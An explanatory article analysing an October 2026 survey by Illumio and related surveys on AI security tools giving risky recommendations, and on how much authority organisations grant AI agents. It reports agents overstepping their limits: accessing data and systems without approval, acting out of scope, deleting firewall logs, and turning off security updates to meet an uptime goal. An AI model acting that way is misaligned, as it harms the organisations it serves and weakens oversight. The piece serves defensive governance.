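# The October 2026 report that AI tools recommend risky security moves

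## What the report found and how it was covered

On 29 October 2026 the technology news site TechRadar published *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* (Cawley, 2026), which covered a report's claim that artificial intelligence (AI) tools were proposing steps that would make organisations less safe. The headline continued, "maybe you shouldn't hand over full control of your systems just yet". The report is probably a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, a Californian company whose software limits how far an intruder can spread through a network. In that survey, 35% of respondents said that AI had made a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed, and 70% said that their organisations now let AI make decisions that needed a person's approval a year earlier.

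The TechRadar article was probably about Illumio's survey, although neither its headline nor its subtitle names Illumio or gives a figure. The evidence is the wording and the dates. TechRadar's headline about risky recommendations fits the survey's 35% finding, and the subtitle, in which Cawley added that AI was making human decisions, fits the 70% finding. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, described the survey for the trade site Help Net Security a week before the TechRadar article. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, covered it for IT Brief New Zealand a week after, on 5 November. The source could still be another report, because other companies were publishing surveys on much the same subject. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, reported one by the software company ServiceNow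 on 23 October, but that headline concerns incidents involving AI agents, not bad advice, so it fits TechRadar's wording less well.

### Recommendations and autonomous actions

Security operations is the daily work of watching for attacks, investigating alerts and responding to them. An alert is an automatic notice of unusual activity on the network, such as a login from a new country or a laptop sending out large files at night. Many alerts have an innocent cause, and analysts need time to find the ones that don't, so a common use of AI is to rank alerts with the most worrying first. AI tools also collect the evidence around an alert, propose an explanation and suggest what to do next. Lagonsin reported that 67% of the organisations in the survey use AI somewhere in this work.

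Illumio itself sells a tool of this kind, the Insights Agent. According to Help Net Security's *Illumio unveils AI Insights Agent to cut alert fatigue*, it monitors network traffic for anomalies, ranks its recommendations by severity and gives users a step-by-step plan for handling an attack. It also matches suspicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. When the tool recommends cutting a compromised machine or program off from the rest of the network, a person can do so with one click.

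That makes it a recommendation, meaning a step that an AI system proposes and that takes effect only if a person or another system carries it out. Suppose someone logs in to a sales manager's account from Lisbon at three in the morning, and an AI tool proposes locking the account. An analyst checks the manager's calendar, finds a business trip and leaves the account alone. The tool was wrong, and dealing with its mistake took the analyst five minutes.

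An autonomous action is a step that an AI agent carries out without a person approving it first. An AI agent, in turn, is an AI system that carries out steps itself, such as running commands or changing settings, as well as answering questions. Zorz contrasts it with a chatbot that drafts emails. In the Lisbon case, an agent with access to the company's login system would lock the account by itself, and the manager would wake up unable to work until somebody noticed and undid the change. The error is the same one as before. What has changed is that a person looks at it after the damage and not before. (If the login had come from a thief, of course, the agent would have shut the thief out while the analyst was still reading the alert.)

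An AI agent does not always act autonomously. Many organisations require human approval, which means a named person must accept a proposed step before it takes effect. Under that rule, the agent only makes recommendations. An administrator can let the same product act alone by changing one setting, so the term "AI agents" in a figure does not show how much authority the agents have.

Vendors, like customers, disagree among themselves about which decisions to leave to AI. Splunk's blog post *AI Should Guide, Not Decide* sorts tasks by how much harm a mistake would do. AI may sometimes decide which alert an analyst should look at first, because mistakes there do little harm and are easy to reverse. For incident response and high-impact access decisions, Splunk would use AI to speed up the analysis and leave the decision to a person. The argument for letting AI decide more is speed. In Computer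 Weekly's *AI is widening the asymmetry between attackers and defenders*, Raghu Nandakumara, Illumio's vice-president of industry strategy, said that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and exploit them at scale, while defenders remain cautious about letting automated systems take remedial action.

### What respondents reported

Illumio's survey included 1,100 people in 10 markets who make decisions about IT or security. Lagonsin's account does not list the markets, give the dates of the fieldwork or name a research firm. The questions about incidents covered the past year. Because the survey reached the press in October 2026, that means roughly the period since autumn 2025.

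Illumio may well have hired an outside firm to run this survey, but the only evidence for that is that it has done so before. Vitreous World ran the August 2025 survey of 1,150 cybersecurity leaders for Illumio's *Lateral Movement in Cyberattacks Continues to Evade Detection, Exposing Critical Visibility Gaps* (2025), and CyberEdge Group surveyed 700 decision-makers in seven countries for Illumio's *Global study exposes critical gap between cyberattack detection and containment*. Both earlier surveys covered how companies detect and contain intruders, and their figures have no bearing on the ones below.

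Lagonsin reported that 76% of organisations had met at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, a category broad enough to include both near misses and real breaches. The most common was a risky recommendation by an AI tool, reported by 35%, or about 385 of the 1,100 respondents. 26% said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have, and 24% said it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

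These four shares add up to 109%, well above the 76% of organisations that reported any trouble, so a good number must have reported more than one kind. Risky recommendations were the most common kind, but they affected fewer than half of the organisations that reported trouble (35 out of every 76).

Lagonsin's account gives no examples of the recommendations respondents had in mind. A plausible one would be advice to open a blocked network connection because an application had stopped working. This might well fix the application, but it would also give an attacker a way in, and a busy engineer trying to restore the application might not think about that. The words "if followed" mean that the 35% covers advice people rejected as well as advice they took. One such recommendation in a year was presumably enough for a respondent to answer yes.

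The other three items concern what AI systems accessed or did, and Illumio based most of its argument on them. An outside attacker has to steal a password or find a flaw to get in. An AI system inside the company may already hold valid credentials and working connections to sensitive systems, because someone gave it them to make it useful. If it then opens the wrong database, the event can look like ordinary work by an authorised account. Zorz made this the central point of the Help Net Security article, writing that in many of the reported cases an agent simply accessed something it was not supposed to.

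TechRadar's emphasis was different. Its headline finding was about what AI tools recommend, but the advice that followed, not to hand over full control, was about letting them act on their own. The unstated assumption is that if a tool sometimes proposes something harmful, an organisation that lets it act without approval will sometimes do something harmful. That is reasonable, but how worrying it is depends on how often the proposals are bad, how often a person would have stopped them, and how much the tool has access to. The 24% who reported an unauthorised action are more direct evidence for TechRadar's advice than the 35% are, because those actions had already happened.

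### How much organisations delegate

Respondents also said how much authority they had given AI and how much of its activity they could see. In the table, the figures for visibility (84%) and late safeguards (62%) come from Zorz, and the others come from Lagonsin.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They delegate to AI decisions that required human approval a year ago | 70% |
| They have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
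| They can fully see and audit every action an AI agent takes | 49% |
| They deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| They are comfortable with AI running security investigations without human review | 32% |
| They are comfortable with AI deploying code changes without supervision | 29% |
| They are comfortable with AI granting or revoking access permissions without supervision | 26% |

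The 70% is the share of organisations that delegate "decisions" to AI, in Lagonsin's wording, or let it "make decisions and take actions", in Zorz's. Neither wording is only about security, and the figure doesn't show how many decisions these organisations delegate or how important they are. A company that lets AI close routine password requests could answer yes in good faith, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations let AI run their security.

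The last three figures in the table cover specific tasks, and only a minority of respondents were comfortable letting AI do each one. In an unreviewed investigation, AI alone decides whether an alert was a real attack, and if it wrongly finds nothing, the intruder stays. A mistake in an unsupervised code change can crash the company's software or open a security hole in it. Access permissions determine what people and programs can open. An agent that grants too much access makes the next break-in worse, and one that revokes too much locks out staff. These questions measured respondents' comfort, not what their organisations do. Some of the 32% may never have let AI close an investigation, and some organisations may allow it despite the respondent's objections.

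The survey can be reconciled with Nandakumara's remark in Computer Weekly about cautious defenders. Most organisations have handed some decisions to AI, but most of their decision-makers would still not let it change access permissions unsupervised.

Most respondents were confident about visibility in general terms, but the share fell by 35 points, to 49%, when the question was about auditing every single action. Auditing an action means establishing afterwards which agent did what, to which system and when. Zorz points out that the difference matters most after something has gone wrong, since nobody can investigate an agent whose actions left no trace. Since 70% delegate decisions and only 49% can audit everything, at least 21% of the organisations, some 230 of them, delegate decisions without being able to audit every action, assuming both percentages refer to the whole sample. The true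 share could be as high as 51%.

Lagonsin also reported that 56% of respondents were willing to accept more cyber risk than 12 months before. Within that group, more than half permit autonomous AI actions in non-production (test) environments, and 47% permit them in production, meaning on live systems that staff or customers depend on, where an error does immediate harm. The 47% is easy to misquote because it is a share of the 56%, or about 26% of all respondents. Lagonsin gives no matching figure for the other 44%, so the overall share of organisations that allow autonomous actions on live systems is at least about a quarter.

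### Beliefs about control and the controls chosen

Lagonsin reported that 82% of respondents thought AI agents need fundamentally different security controls from traditional software, and that 69% thought limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every possible threat, though the second option was unattractive.

Only 25% of respondents named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls for AI, ranking that control last. In practice, it is an allow-list, a short written list of the systems and data an agent may use and the actions it may take. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so the limits apply whatever the agent tries to do. Guardrails, meaning instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, ranked near the top, according to Zorz. They work only as long as the AI follows them.

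The contradiction is smaller than it looks from the ranking, though it is still, as Zorz calls it, "the odd part". Outside containment and human oversight also came near the top. Containment restricts what an agent can reach, so respondents who picked it were acting on the belief that access matters most, without writing a list of permitted actions. Each respondent also had two picks, so six equally popular options would have drawn 33% apiece, not far above the 25% that the last-place option received.

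Similarly, just 27% of respondents said that frontier AI, the most advanced models, had made network segmentation or microsegmentation more important. Network segmentation divides a network into parts with controlled connections to limit how far trouble can spread, and microsegmentation does the same down to single machines or programs. Segmentation is one of the more obvious ways to limit what an agent can reach. Illumio sells it, so the company has a commercial reason to regard 27% as too low. Respondents might also have answered no because they already considered segmentation important.

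Nandakumara says the gap exists because it is hard to define in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to interrupt the workflow that made the agent useful. Organisations therefore plan to tighten the limits once they understand the agent better, but in Nandakumara's experience they rarely do. This could explain why 62% deployed AI tools before the safeguards were in place, but haste or pressure from above could explain it just as well.

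Zorz also asked who answers for an agent's mistakes. Nandakumara thinks the organisation that switched the agent on, not the vendor, is always responsible for what it does, and that the business leader who approved its use should own the outcome. Nandakumara holds the chief information security officer responsible only for what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly someone can stop it. Nandakumara considers financial services furthest ahead on accountability, because Britain's senior managers regime and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority both expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. Most boards elsewhere, Nandakumara says, do not ask who that person is before an agent goes live.

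## What the survey figures can and cannot show

The 35% in Illumio's survey is a share of respondents, not of recommendations. About one respondent in three could recall at least one occasion in the past year when AI recommended something that would have created a security risk. A company with one bad case counts once whether it received ten recommendations or ten thousand, and so does a company with fifty bad cases.

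### From respondents to recommendations

How often the AI was wrong depends on how much advice it gave, which neither Lagonsin nor Zorz reports. Suppose an organisation receives n recommendations in a year, each risky with probability p. The chance that none is risky is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one risky recommendation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.35 gives p = 1 − 0.65^(1/n).

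| Recommendations per organisation per year (n) | Implied chance that one is risky (p) | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2% | 24 |
| 100 | 0.43% | 230 |
| 1,000 | 0.043% | 2,300 |

The survey's 35% figure is compatible with very different error rates, depending on how often organisations use the tools. A security team whose AI tool proposes a response to three alerts a day receives about 1,000 recommendations a year. If every organisation were like that, the 35% would mean that about one recommendation in 2,300 was bad. If every organisation instead asked a chatbot for security advice once a month, it would mean one bad answer in 28. Few managers would worry about an error rate of one in 2,300, but most would not let a tool with an error rate of one in 28 change firewall settings.

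The formula assumes that risky recommendations are independent of each other, that every organisation receives the same number of recommendations, and that respondents notice every risky one. None of these assumptions is quite true. Suppose half the organisations receive 10 recommendations a year and half receive 190, so that the average is still 100. The implied p rises from 0.43% to about 0.55%, because heavy users have repeat cases that the 35% does not include. Errors that come in batches have the same effect. A tool that works from an outdated map of a company's network may repeat one mistake for weeks, but the company still counts only once. If people notice only half of the risky recommendations, the true p is about double the figure in the table. Only false alarms, where a respondent remembers sound advice as dangerous, make the implied p too high.

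There is good evidence that bad advice is spread unevenly across teams. The SANS Institute, an American organisation that trains security staff, surveyed 536 IT and security professionals for *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026). It asked how many times in the past 12 months an AI security tool had given guidance that led the respondent's team in the wrong direction. Of the respondents, 32% answered never, 23% one to five times, 20% six to ten, 13% eleven to twenty and 9% more than twenty. This means 42% reported at least six cases. If all teams had received equal amounts of equally reliable advice, and 32% had no bad case, the average would be about 1.1 cases per team and only around one team in a thousand would reach six.

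About two-thirds of the SANS respondents had been misled at least once, nearly double Illumio's 35%, but the questions differ. The SANS question counts guidance that led a team in the wrong direction without creating any security risk, for instance by sending an analyst after a false alarm for an afternoon. It counts only guidance that someone followed at least partway, while Illumio's includes advice that someone rejected immediately.

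### Errors larger than the sampling error

If Illumio had drawn its 1,100 respondents at random, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 1,100), or about 2.8 percentage points. The true share would then probably lie between 32% and 38%. With n at 100, that range changes p only from 0.39% to 0.47%, a tiny difference compared with the hundredfold one between the top and bottom rows of the table. The margin doesn't account for who agreed to take part. People who have had trouble with AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

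Memory is a bigger problem, because few organisations keep a count of AI errors that a respondent could look up. In the SANS survey, only 17% tracked how often their AI raised false alarms as a formal measure, and only 25% tracked what share of real threats it caught. Most people answering a question about the past year are probably relying on what they remember or what colleagues told them. Illumio's respondents are decision-makers, and an engineer who quickly dismisses a bad suggestion has no particular reason to report it to them.

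Answers can also depend on the respondent's job. SANS asked a separate group of senior security leaders the same question, and 50% said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley treats the gap as a real difference in perception, and it may be, but only 57 leaders answered. Their 50% therefore has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the 14-point gap is barely larger than chance could produce. The security company Darktrace found a smaller gap in the same direction in its own survey, where 18% of executives thought AI had a high level of autonomy in their security operations, compared with 14% of all respondents.

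Neither Lagonsin nor Zorz defines "security risk". One respondent might count advice to postpone a software update for a week, while another might count only advice that would have exposed the customer database. The term "AI" is also vague. Cawley's headline about risky security moves suggests bad advice from security tools, but a general chatbot that tells a salesperson to share a client list through a public link has also recommended something that creates a security risk. Only 67% of the organisations use AI in security operations. If all the organisations that received risky recommendations were in that group, they made up 52% of it. If as many as possible were outside the group, the share within it could be as low as 3%.

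The most important gap is that respondents could report only advice that somebody recognised as risky. Human reviewers presumably caught and stopped many of these recommendations, as they are meant to. Advice that looked sensible, went into effect and left a weakness nobody has found yet does more harm, but the 35% excludes it. An organisation with careful reviewers might therefore report more risky recommendations than a careless one using the same tool. A rise in the figure next year could likewise mean worse advice, better checking or more use of AI.

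The 35% also doesn't show how often people followed the advice. In a different survey, by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 45% believed that their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The Help Net Security article doesn't make clear whether this is 45% of all respondents or only of those whose companies had rolled out AI quickly, and the figure covers AI output of every kind. Still, it is a reason to doubt that someone catches every bad recommendation.

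### Lost denominators and changed wording

Of the 56% of respondents willing to accept more cyber risk, 47% permit autonomous actions in production. The share of the whole sample that permits them could be anywhere from 26% to 70%, depending on what the other 44% do, so a headline saying that 47% of companies let AI act alone on live systems would be a guess.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported a fall from 75% in July to 56% in August in VentureBeat's survey on the same subject. Both figures cover only organisations that already deploy autonomous agents, a narrower group than the headline suggests. They also combine organisations that let automated checks alone approve certain changes with others building systems to allow this within a year. Companies rarely redesign how they release software in a month, so some of the 19-point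 drop may come from different people answering each month.

Paraphrases have changed the meaning of the 70% figure in Illumio's survey. Lagonsin and Zorz both wrote of work that needed human approval a year ago. The summary attached to Zorz's article shortens this to organisations that "let agents act without human sign-off", which drops the comparison with last year and sounds like a general policy. Cawley's subtitle, "Human decisions are being made by AI", has no qualifications. Neither Lagonsin nor Zorz quotes the survey question, so only Illumio's questionnaire could show which version is closest. Until then, Lagonsin's is the safest to repeat because it mentions only decisions, not actions.

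Darktrace also reports a 70% figure, but it means nearly the opposite. In its survey, 70% of security professionals said that AI in their security operations can act only with human approval, and 14% said it can act independently, including by taking some remediation actions. Both companies' figures can be right, since an organisation may let AI reset passwords unsupervised and still require a person to approve every response to an attack.

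The same thing happened to a survey by Riverbed, a company that sells network monitoring software. Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) carries the announcement that 77% require human approval. Three days later, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, which appears to describe the same survey, that 77% hesitate to let AI act without it. These claims differ because a company that hesitates may have no rule requiring approval and may already be letting AI act.

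### What Illumio stands to gain

Illumio uses the survey to argue that organisations should limit what AI can reach. Readers who accept that argument are likely customers for Illumio Segmentation, one of its products.

The company has drawn similar lessons from earlier surveys on other subjects. In Illumio's *Lateral movement in cyberattacks continues to evade detection*, which covered a 2025 survey about spotting intruders, chief executive Andrew Rubin said that a focus on breach containment was part of the only strategy that scales. When Illumio published its later survey of 700 decision-makers, Nandakumara called microsegmentation one of the few controls that both improve visibility and limit an intruder's movement. Three surveys with different questions have all led to containment, which suggests that Illumio would have recommended it whatever the respondents said. (The recommendation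 may still be good. Plenty of people who sell locks are right about burglars.)

None of this is evidence that Illumio invented or altered any figures. A sponsor usually influences a survey by choosing which questions to ask, how broadly to define trouble and which results to put first. The 76% with "at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign" deserves suspicion on those grounds, because a warning sign can be almost anything. The 35% deserves less suspicion. Illumio sells an AI tool that makes security recommendations, so a finding that AI makes risky ones is slightly awkward for it. Segmentation also doesn't improve the advice, though it can limit the damage when someone follows bad advice. The finding that only 27% think frontier AI has made segmentation more important is unflattering to Illumio too, although a company can present low interest in its product as proof that the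 market needs educating.

For the 2025 survey, Illumio gave the fieldwork dates, 1 to 13 August, and listed the seven countries covered. Readers could judge the 35% figure for themselves if Illumio published the same details for the 2026 survey, along with the exact questions and how it found its respondents.

### Other surveys from autumn 2026

Four other surveys published between September and November 2026 cover neighbouring ground. The table sets each one's most relevant result beside Illumio's.

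| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Result | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | At least one risky AI recommendation in the past year | 35% | Illumio, which sells network segmentation |
| Trellix | 600 chief information security officers | At least one insider incident linked to AI in the past 12 months | 95% | Trellix, a security company |
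| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 business decision-makers | Whether AI can act without routine review or approval | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI | Probably Avanade, a technology consultancy |
| Palo Alto Networks | Organisations in several regions and industries | Inability to reconstruct an AI agent's actions | 40% | Palo Alto Networks, a security company |
| Zeltser and Yu | Over 300 security professionals | Which AI assets organisations protect, and how | Parts that make agents work are the least protected | Two authors of free security frameworks |

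Trellix's results are the most useful for interpreting the 35%, because the company asked about both the organisations affected and the share of incidents. An insider incident is trouble caused by someone or something that already has legitimate access. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* that 95% of the companies had at least one insider incident involving an AI agent or other autonomous system. But among the 587 companies that had any insider incident, AI systems accounted for an average of only 28% of incidents. Careless employees and other trusted users accounted for 43%, and malicious ones for 29%. Reading the 95% as AI's share of incidents would therefore overstate that share more than threefold. Pogorelec also warns that the 95% does not show how many incidents were serious.

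Trellix's respondents all worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Large companies have more staff, systems and AI, so they have more chances to experience at least one of whatever a survey counts. That may explain part of the gap between Trellix's 95% and Illumio's 76% for any AI-related issue or warning sign, but the surveys' different definitions probably explain more.

Surveys also differ on how often AI agents exceed their authority. Only 24% of Illumio's respondents said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action, but *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that 65% of enterprises in a survey by Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. This is probably the survey of 202 IT and security leaders, published with Cequence Security, that *Survey finds AI access controls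 lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) described a day later. With 202 respondents, the margin of error is about 7 points, far too small to explain the 41-point gap. But every organisation in that survey was deploying or evaluating AI agents, and an action can be out of scope without being unauthorised. For example, an agent that tidies a folder nobody asked it to tidy has gone beyond its task, even if it had permission to open the folder.

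The surveys gave broadly similar results on delegation. Pogorelec reported that in each of the five categories of AI in the Vanson Bourne survey, more than half of respondents said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval. The share was lowest for standalone generative tools and highest for chatbots and virtual agents. The respondents, business managers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, described what they believed their own teams were running. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in the Palo Alto Networks survey, nearly three-quarters of organisations let agents modify code, production environments, or the settings of the pipeline that tests and releases code. None of these results shows how many of the delegated tasks could do serious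 damage.

Illumio and Palo Alto Networks also both found that organisations have trouble keeping track of agents. In Illumio's survey, 49% could fully see and audit every action, and the other 51% could not or did not know. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 40% had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, and 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. The 51% and 40% figures are close, but the 40% may leave out organisations that lack the ability to reconstruct actions and have never needed to try. The headlines are less precise than the finding. Pogorelec's uses "struggle" for the 40%, and the title of Riley (2026), *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, applies the word to organisations in general.

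The Trellix and Illumio figures don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys asked about different things. In Trellix's survey, 63% of respondents said they lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools. In Illumio's, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems. A security chief may have complete logs of the company's official agents without knowing which chatbot the marketing department uses.

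This agreement should carry less weight than the number of surveys suggests. Saying that controls ought to be better commits a respondent to nothing, so it is unsurprising that 87% of Vanson Bourne's respondents said so. Several of the sponsors also sell remedies, which differ. Illumio recommends limiting what AI can reach. Trellix's chief information security officer, David Soto, wants companies to govern agents like privileged users, but also to build security operations that run on AI agents. Two companies with similar worries about AI can therefore recommend opposite changes in how much of it to use.

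Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, and Sounil Yu, the creator of a widely used chart for planning security, ran their survey as part of their work on the AI Defense Matrix, a free guide to which parts of an AI system need protecting. The survey is not connected to a product of that kind. SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) distinguishes security for AI, which means protecting AI systems themselves, from AI for security, which means using AI to defend everything else. Illumio's survey mixes the two, but Zeltser and Yu asked only about security for AI, so their results cannot confirm or refute a claim about how often AI gives bad advice.

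The survey results in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) support Illumio on access and responsibility. Agents' identities (the credentials they act with) were among the assets that worried respondents most and among those least likely to have dedicated controls. Security leadership was primarily accountable for decisions about securing AI at fewer than half of the organisations, and one in eight respondents said their organisation had not yet decided who was.

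The sample was also self-selected. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser invited anyone whose job included securing AI to answer ten questions anonymously and pass the survey on to a peer. People who follow a security expert's blog and volunteer for such a survey probably think about AI security more than most, so ordinary organisations may be less well protected than those surveyed. But Zeltser and Yu published the questions and the data behind every finding, so readers can check which question each percentage is based on and how many people answered it.

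## Three views on how much authority AI should have

Cawley advises against handing AI full control, and an organisation can follow that advice in several ways. It can require a person to approve every consequential change. It can restrict what an AI agent can reach and scrutinise each decision less. It can also let the agent act alone where delay would be harmful or a mistake is easy to undo, and have people review everything else. Each approach has serious supporters, many of whom work for companies that sell it.

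### A person approves consequential changes

In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to require a person's approval before agents carry out high-impact actions. One of the six, the American agency CISA (2026), released the guidance on 1 May.

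Their reason is that agents make mistakes, some of which a person would recognise at once. Language models may give a plausible answer when they lack the knowledge for a correct one, and an agent can also pursue its goal too literally. In the agencies' example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts. This would meet the agent's target, but an administrator who saw the proposal first would refuse it, with the loss of a few minutes.

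Durbin (2026), in *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, takes a similar position for the Information Security Forum, a membership body that advises organisations on security. Durbin mainly objects to the sales pitch that a company can install an autonomous defence and stop thinking about it, and warns against confusing automation with safety.

Nobody proposes that a person approve every action an agent takes. An agent investigating one alert may look up dozens of records, and a person who had to approve each lookup might as well do the investigation themselves. The agencies therefore tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and how easily someone can undo them. The table sorts five steps roughly this way, though another company could reasonably sort them differently.

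| Proposed step | Harm if it is wrong | Can someone undo it? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect login records for an alert | A few wasted minutes | Nothing to undo | No approval |
| Cut one laptop off from the network | One employee stops working | Yes, in minutes | No approval, but tell an analyst |
| Disable an account that processes payments | Customers cannot pay | The account yes, the lost sales no | Approval |
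| Delete old security logs | Investigators lose evidence | Often not | Approval |
| Open a system to the whole internet | An intruder may get in | The setting yes, the intrusion no | Approval or a ban |

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Anyone with the right permission can switch a payment account back on in seconds, but the customers who gave up at the checkout have gone elsewhere. The agencies would put a checkpoint before system resets, traffic leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. For moderate stakes, they suggest that several agents approve a step, and for high stakes that a person does so as well. (Two agents built on the same model may share a blind spot, so the second opinion could be worth less than it sounds.)

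The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which steps need approval. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly classified a step as harmless would both propose it and decide that nobody needs to review it.

In a well-built approval system, the agent writes out a proposed change but has no permission to make it. A separate program holds the request and sends it to a named person, who accepts, rejects or edits it. If the person accepts, the program issues a temporary credential for that change alone. The program also has to check that the agent runs the exact command the person read, because approving a general intention ("restore the connection") would let the agent choose the command after approval.

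The information an approver sees matters as much as the power to approve or reject an action. In *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), a sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive, the automation company Tines describes an agent that recommends disabling an account because of suspicious activity. The account supports payment processing. The agent may be right about the threat, but a risk score doesn't show whether disabling the account would pause a background task or stop customers from buying things. To judge that, the approver needs to know which processes depend on the account and who owns the service.

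An approver should also see the exact change, the evidence for it and how to reverse it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents show where the key parts of their answers came from, so that a reviewer can open the original log entry instead of relying on the agent's summary. A list of rejected alternatives would help, since a reviewer who sees only one fix is likely to ask whether it works rather than whether a safer one exists.

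Someone also has to decide what happens when the approver can't be reached, for example because they are on a flight. Tines advises that "Silence should not become accidental permission". The company wants security teams and the owners of each service to agree in advance when immediate action is allowed and who stands in for an absent approver. Few seem to have done this. Of the 70 security leaders and practitioners Tines surveyed, 64% used AI to detect threats and 26% used it to contain them, for instance by disabling an account.

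Approval also links each change to a person, though the person who clicks "approve" isn't necessarily the one who should answer for the result. The agencies ask organisations to state explicitly who is responsible for an agent's errors. Illumio's Nandakumara told Zorz that an agent with no identifiable owner shouldn't be in production. Without a named owner, the blame tends to fall on the security team by default, or perhaps on the junior engineer who was handling approvals at the time.

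The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a stricter limit than most supporters of approval would set. Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of security operations, where even routine work involves login records and the power to disconnect machines. But the agencies also explain in some detail how to supervise high-impact actions, so they evidently expect organisations to use agents for more than low-risk work.

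### Limits on what an agent can reach

Nandakumara would focus on limiting what AI agents can access. Agents pursue goals persistently, he told Lagonsin, so "trying to anticipate every action is a losing battle". An agent that fails one way may try another, and anyone judging its actions in advance has to think of them all. An access limit needs less foresight. If an agent cannot open the payroll database, it won't do so even if it misunderstands its task, reasons badly or follows instructions that an attacker hid in an email.

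The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give an example that supports this argument. A company lets an agent install software updates and, for convenience, gives it permission to change files almost anywhere. Someone outside the IT department asks it to install an update on all devices and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which destroys the record of who has been trying to get in. If it could write only to the folders that updates need, it could not have deleted the logs, however the request was worded.

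Michael Scott, the chief information security officer of Immuta, which sells software for controlling access to data, argued that an agent should have less access than the person it works for. He was interviewed by Zorz (2026) in *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. Many companies assume that an assistant may see whatever its user may see. An employee with access to a hundred systems uses a handful of them and has some idea of why the others are off limits for a given job, but an agent may find a route through a system that the employee never meant it to use.

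Scott also thinks agents accumulate excessive access differently from people. Employees gradually collect too many permissions by keeping old ones when they change jobs, and security teams know how to find this problem. An agent may work for several employees with different permissions on the same day. It may also create a second agent to do part of a task, one that nobody considered when deciding what the first could access.

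#### Separate accounts and minimal permissions

The first practical step is to give each agent its own account. According to Immuta's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Identity And How That Changes Everything* (2026), most large companies rolling out AI skip this step. They let the agent use a person's credentials, or run every agent under one shared account, because that is the quickest way to start. An agent using a person's credentials has all of that person's access, and its actions look like theirs in the logs. A shared account gives each agent all the access that any of them needs.

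If agents have separate accounts, a company can still record on whose behalf each one acted. *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes one method. When an agent asks for a file, it presents a token, a digital pass that names the agent and, nested inside, the person who sent it. If that agent hands part of the job to another, the new token contains the old one. An investigator can then read the layers from the outside in to find the person who sent the first agent.

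The handover should never add access. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Authorization*, an industry body sets the rule that an agent's permissions may only shrink when it delegates to another. A simple way to apply Scott's principle as well is to take the overlap of three sets:

access = (what the user may do) ∩ (what the agent may do) ∩ (what the task needs)

Suppose a finance manager who can open accounts, contracts and staff records asks an AI agent to check one invoice. The agent's own permissions cover accounts and contracts but not staff records. For this task, it gets only the invoice and the contract the invoice refers to, because it doesn't need the other contracts.

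The third set is the difficult one because it changes with every request. Immuta's *Where AI Breaks Traditional Data Governance* criticizes older methods on the same grounds, since they would need a new role or group for every possible scenario. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends. They also want the system to check permission at every action, because an agent that got permission once at start-up may keep using it after the reason for it has gone.

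#### Permitted actions and network segmentation

An allow-list blocks every action it doesn't name, including any that the writer of a deny list might forget to forbid. Its value depends mostly on how specific its entries are. "May change firewall rules" permits nearly any change, while "may add an address from the approved supplier list to an existing supplier rule" permits only that kind of change. The agencies also want to prohibit agents from changing their own permissions, because an agent that could do so could bypass the list.

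Segmentation is a backup for when the list fails. Nandakumara wants companies to enforce limits both inside the application and in the infrastructure beneath it. If a bug lets the agent bypass the application's rules, the network can still block it from connecting to a system it has no need to use. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent works in a poorly segmented network. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. With proper segmentation, the attacker could still have misused the support agent but would have found it much harder to reach the refunds.

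Illumio and Immuta both sell such controls. The government agencies recommend the same measures, along with human approval, and their advice counts for more because they don't sell the controls.

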